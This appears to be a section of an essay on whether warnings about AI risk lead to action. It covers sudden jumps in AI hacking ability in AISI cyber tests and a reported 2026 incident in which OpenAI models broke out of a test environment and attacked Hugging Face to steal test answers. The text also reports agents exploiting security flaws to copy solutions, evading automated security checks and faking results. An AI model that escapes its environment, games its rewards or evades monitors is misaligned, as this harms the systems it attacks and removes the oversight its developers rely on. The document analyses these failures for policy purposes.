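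### Sudden jumps in ability

A model that tends to break rules is survivable while it lacks the ability to do much harm, so warnings are most useful if ability grows slowly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, experts spent five months building the test and expected it to remain unsolved for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while the two later models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and nobody was defending the network.

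Other tests of the same pair of models show a smaller change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security company, grades its challenges by difficulty:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, whole network | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |

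The difficulty grades are imperfect, since Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. But its scores showed that it already had some of the ability its successor would need.

Arithmetic explains part of the contrast. An attack may need many steps, and failing at any one of them stops it. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability *q*, it finishes the attack with probability *q³²*. Raising *q* from 90 to 99 per cent therefore raises the chance of finishing from 3 to 72 per cent. In an earlier AISI test with 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average and Claude Mythos Preview 22, but Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts.

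Gradual progress in ability can therefore produce a sudden change in consequences. A regulator that waits for a model to pass the hardest test may get no warning. It would do better to set hold points at partial progress, such as when a model completes half the steps in an attack. That would have given some warning with the earlier test, but it would not help with an ability that no test measures.

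### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face without human direction. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises with reduced safeguards. The models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions to steal the answers to the test they were taking, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

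Smaller failures preceded the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. OpenAI concluded that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour. In one case, an agent meant to rebuild a program used a security flaw to look at the original, copied it and still received credit.

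People who argue that AI failures will be gradual expect roughly this pattern, in which the same fault appears in milder forms first. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research also found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans. The weak point was the response, which the calculation assumes will always follow once someone detects a warning.

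The next failure may not be as visible. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who took part in the investigation, calls the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that Soares told the Associated Press people should take it as a warning not to make models smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more sceptical, noting that the same abilities help defenders and that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the company missed the earlier signs.

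### Have warnings led to action?

OpenAI responded to the breach within months. It rewrote its safety rules, and it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls when it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. These responses are closer to the six-month case than the four-year one, although OpenAI controlled both the evidence and the decision.

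The American government has also acted quickly, but without binding rules. Kahn and Forlini describe the events. In April 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed security officials. In June the government issued an executive order inviting developers to give it 30 days' access before release, and specified that this was not a mandatory licence. Later that week it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way round the safeguards on one of them. It lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened those safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on 9 July.

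Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. Officials had recognized a real danger, but their talks with OpenAI concerned the safeguards for public release, and the attack came from a test inside the company with safeguards reduced. Peter Wallich, formerly of AISI, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing regulation does not cover such internal use.

Some people had expected legislators to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". More than four months after the breach, Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. If the rate of severe failures is constant, as the calculation assumes, each further year of delay means that a response misses about a tenth of the cases it would otherwise catch. If the rate is doubling, the loss grows every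 year.

A fast response can also make matters worse if it suppresses the warnings and leaves the fault in place. Penalising the cheating that monitors detect may teach a model to cheat in ways they do not detect, and a year with no detected cheating would then be falsely reassuring. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A record of an agent's actions can show that it cheated, but investigators may need the training data to find out whether the developer had rewarded it for cheating.
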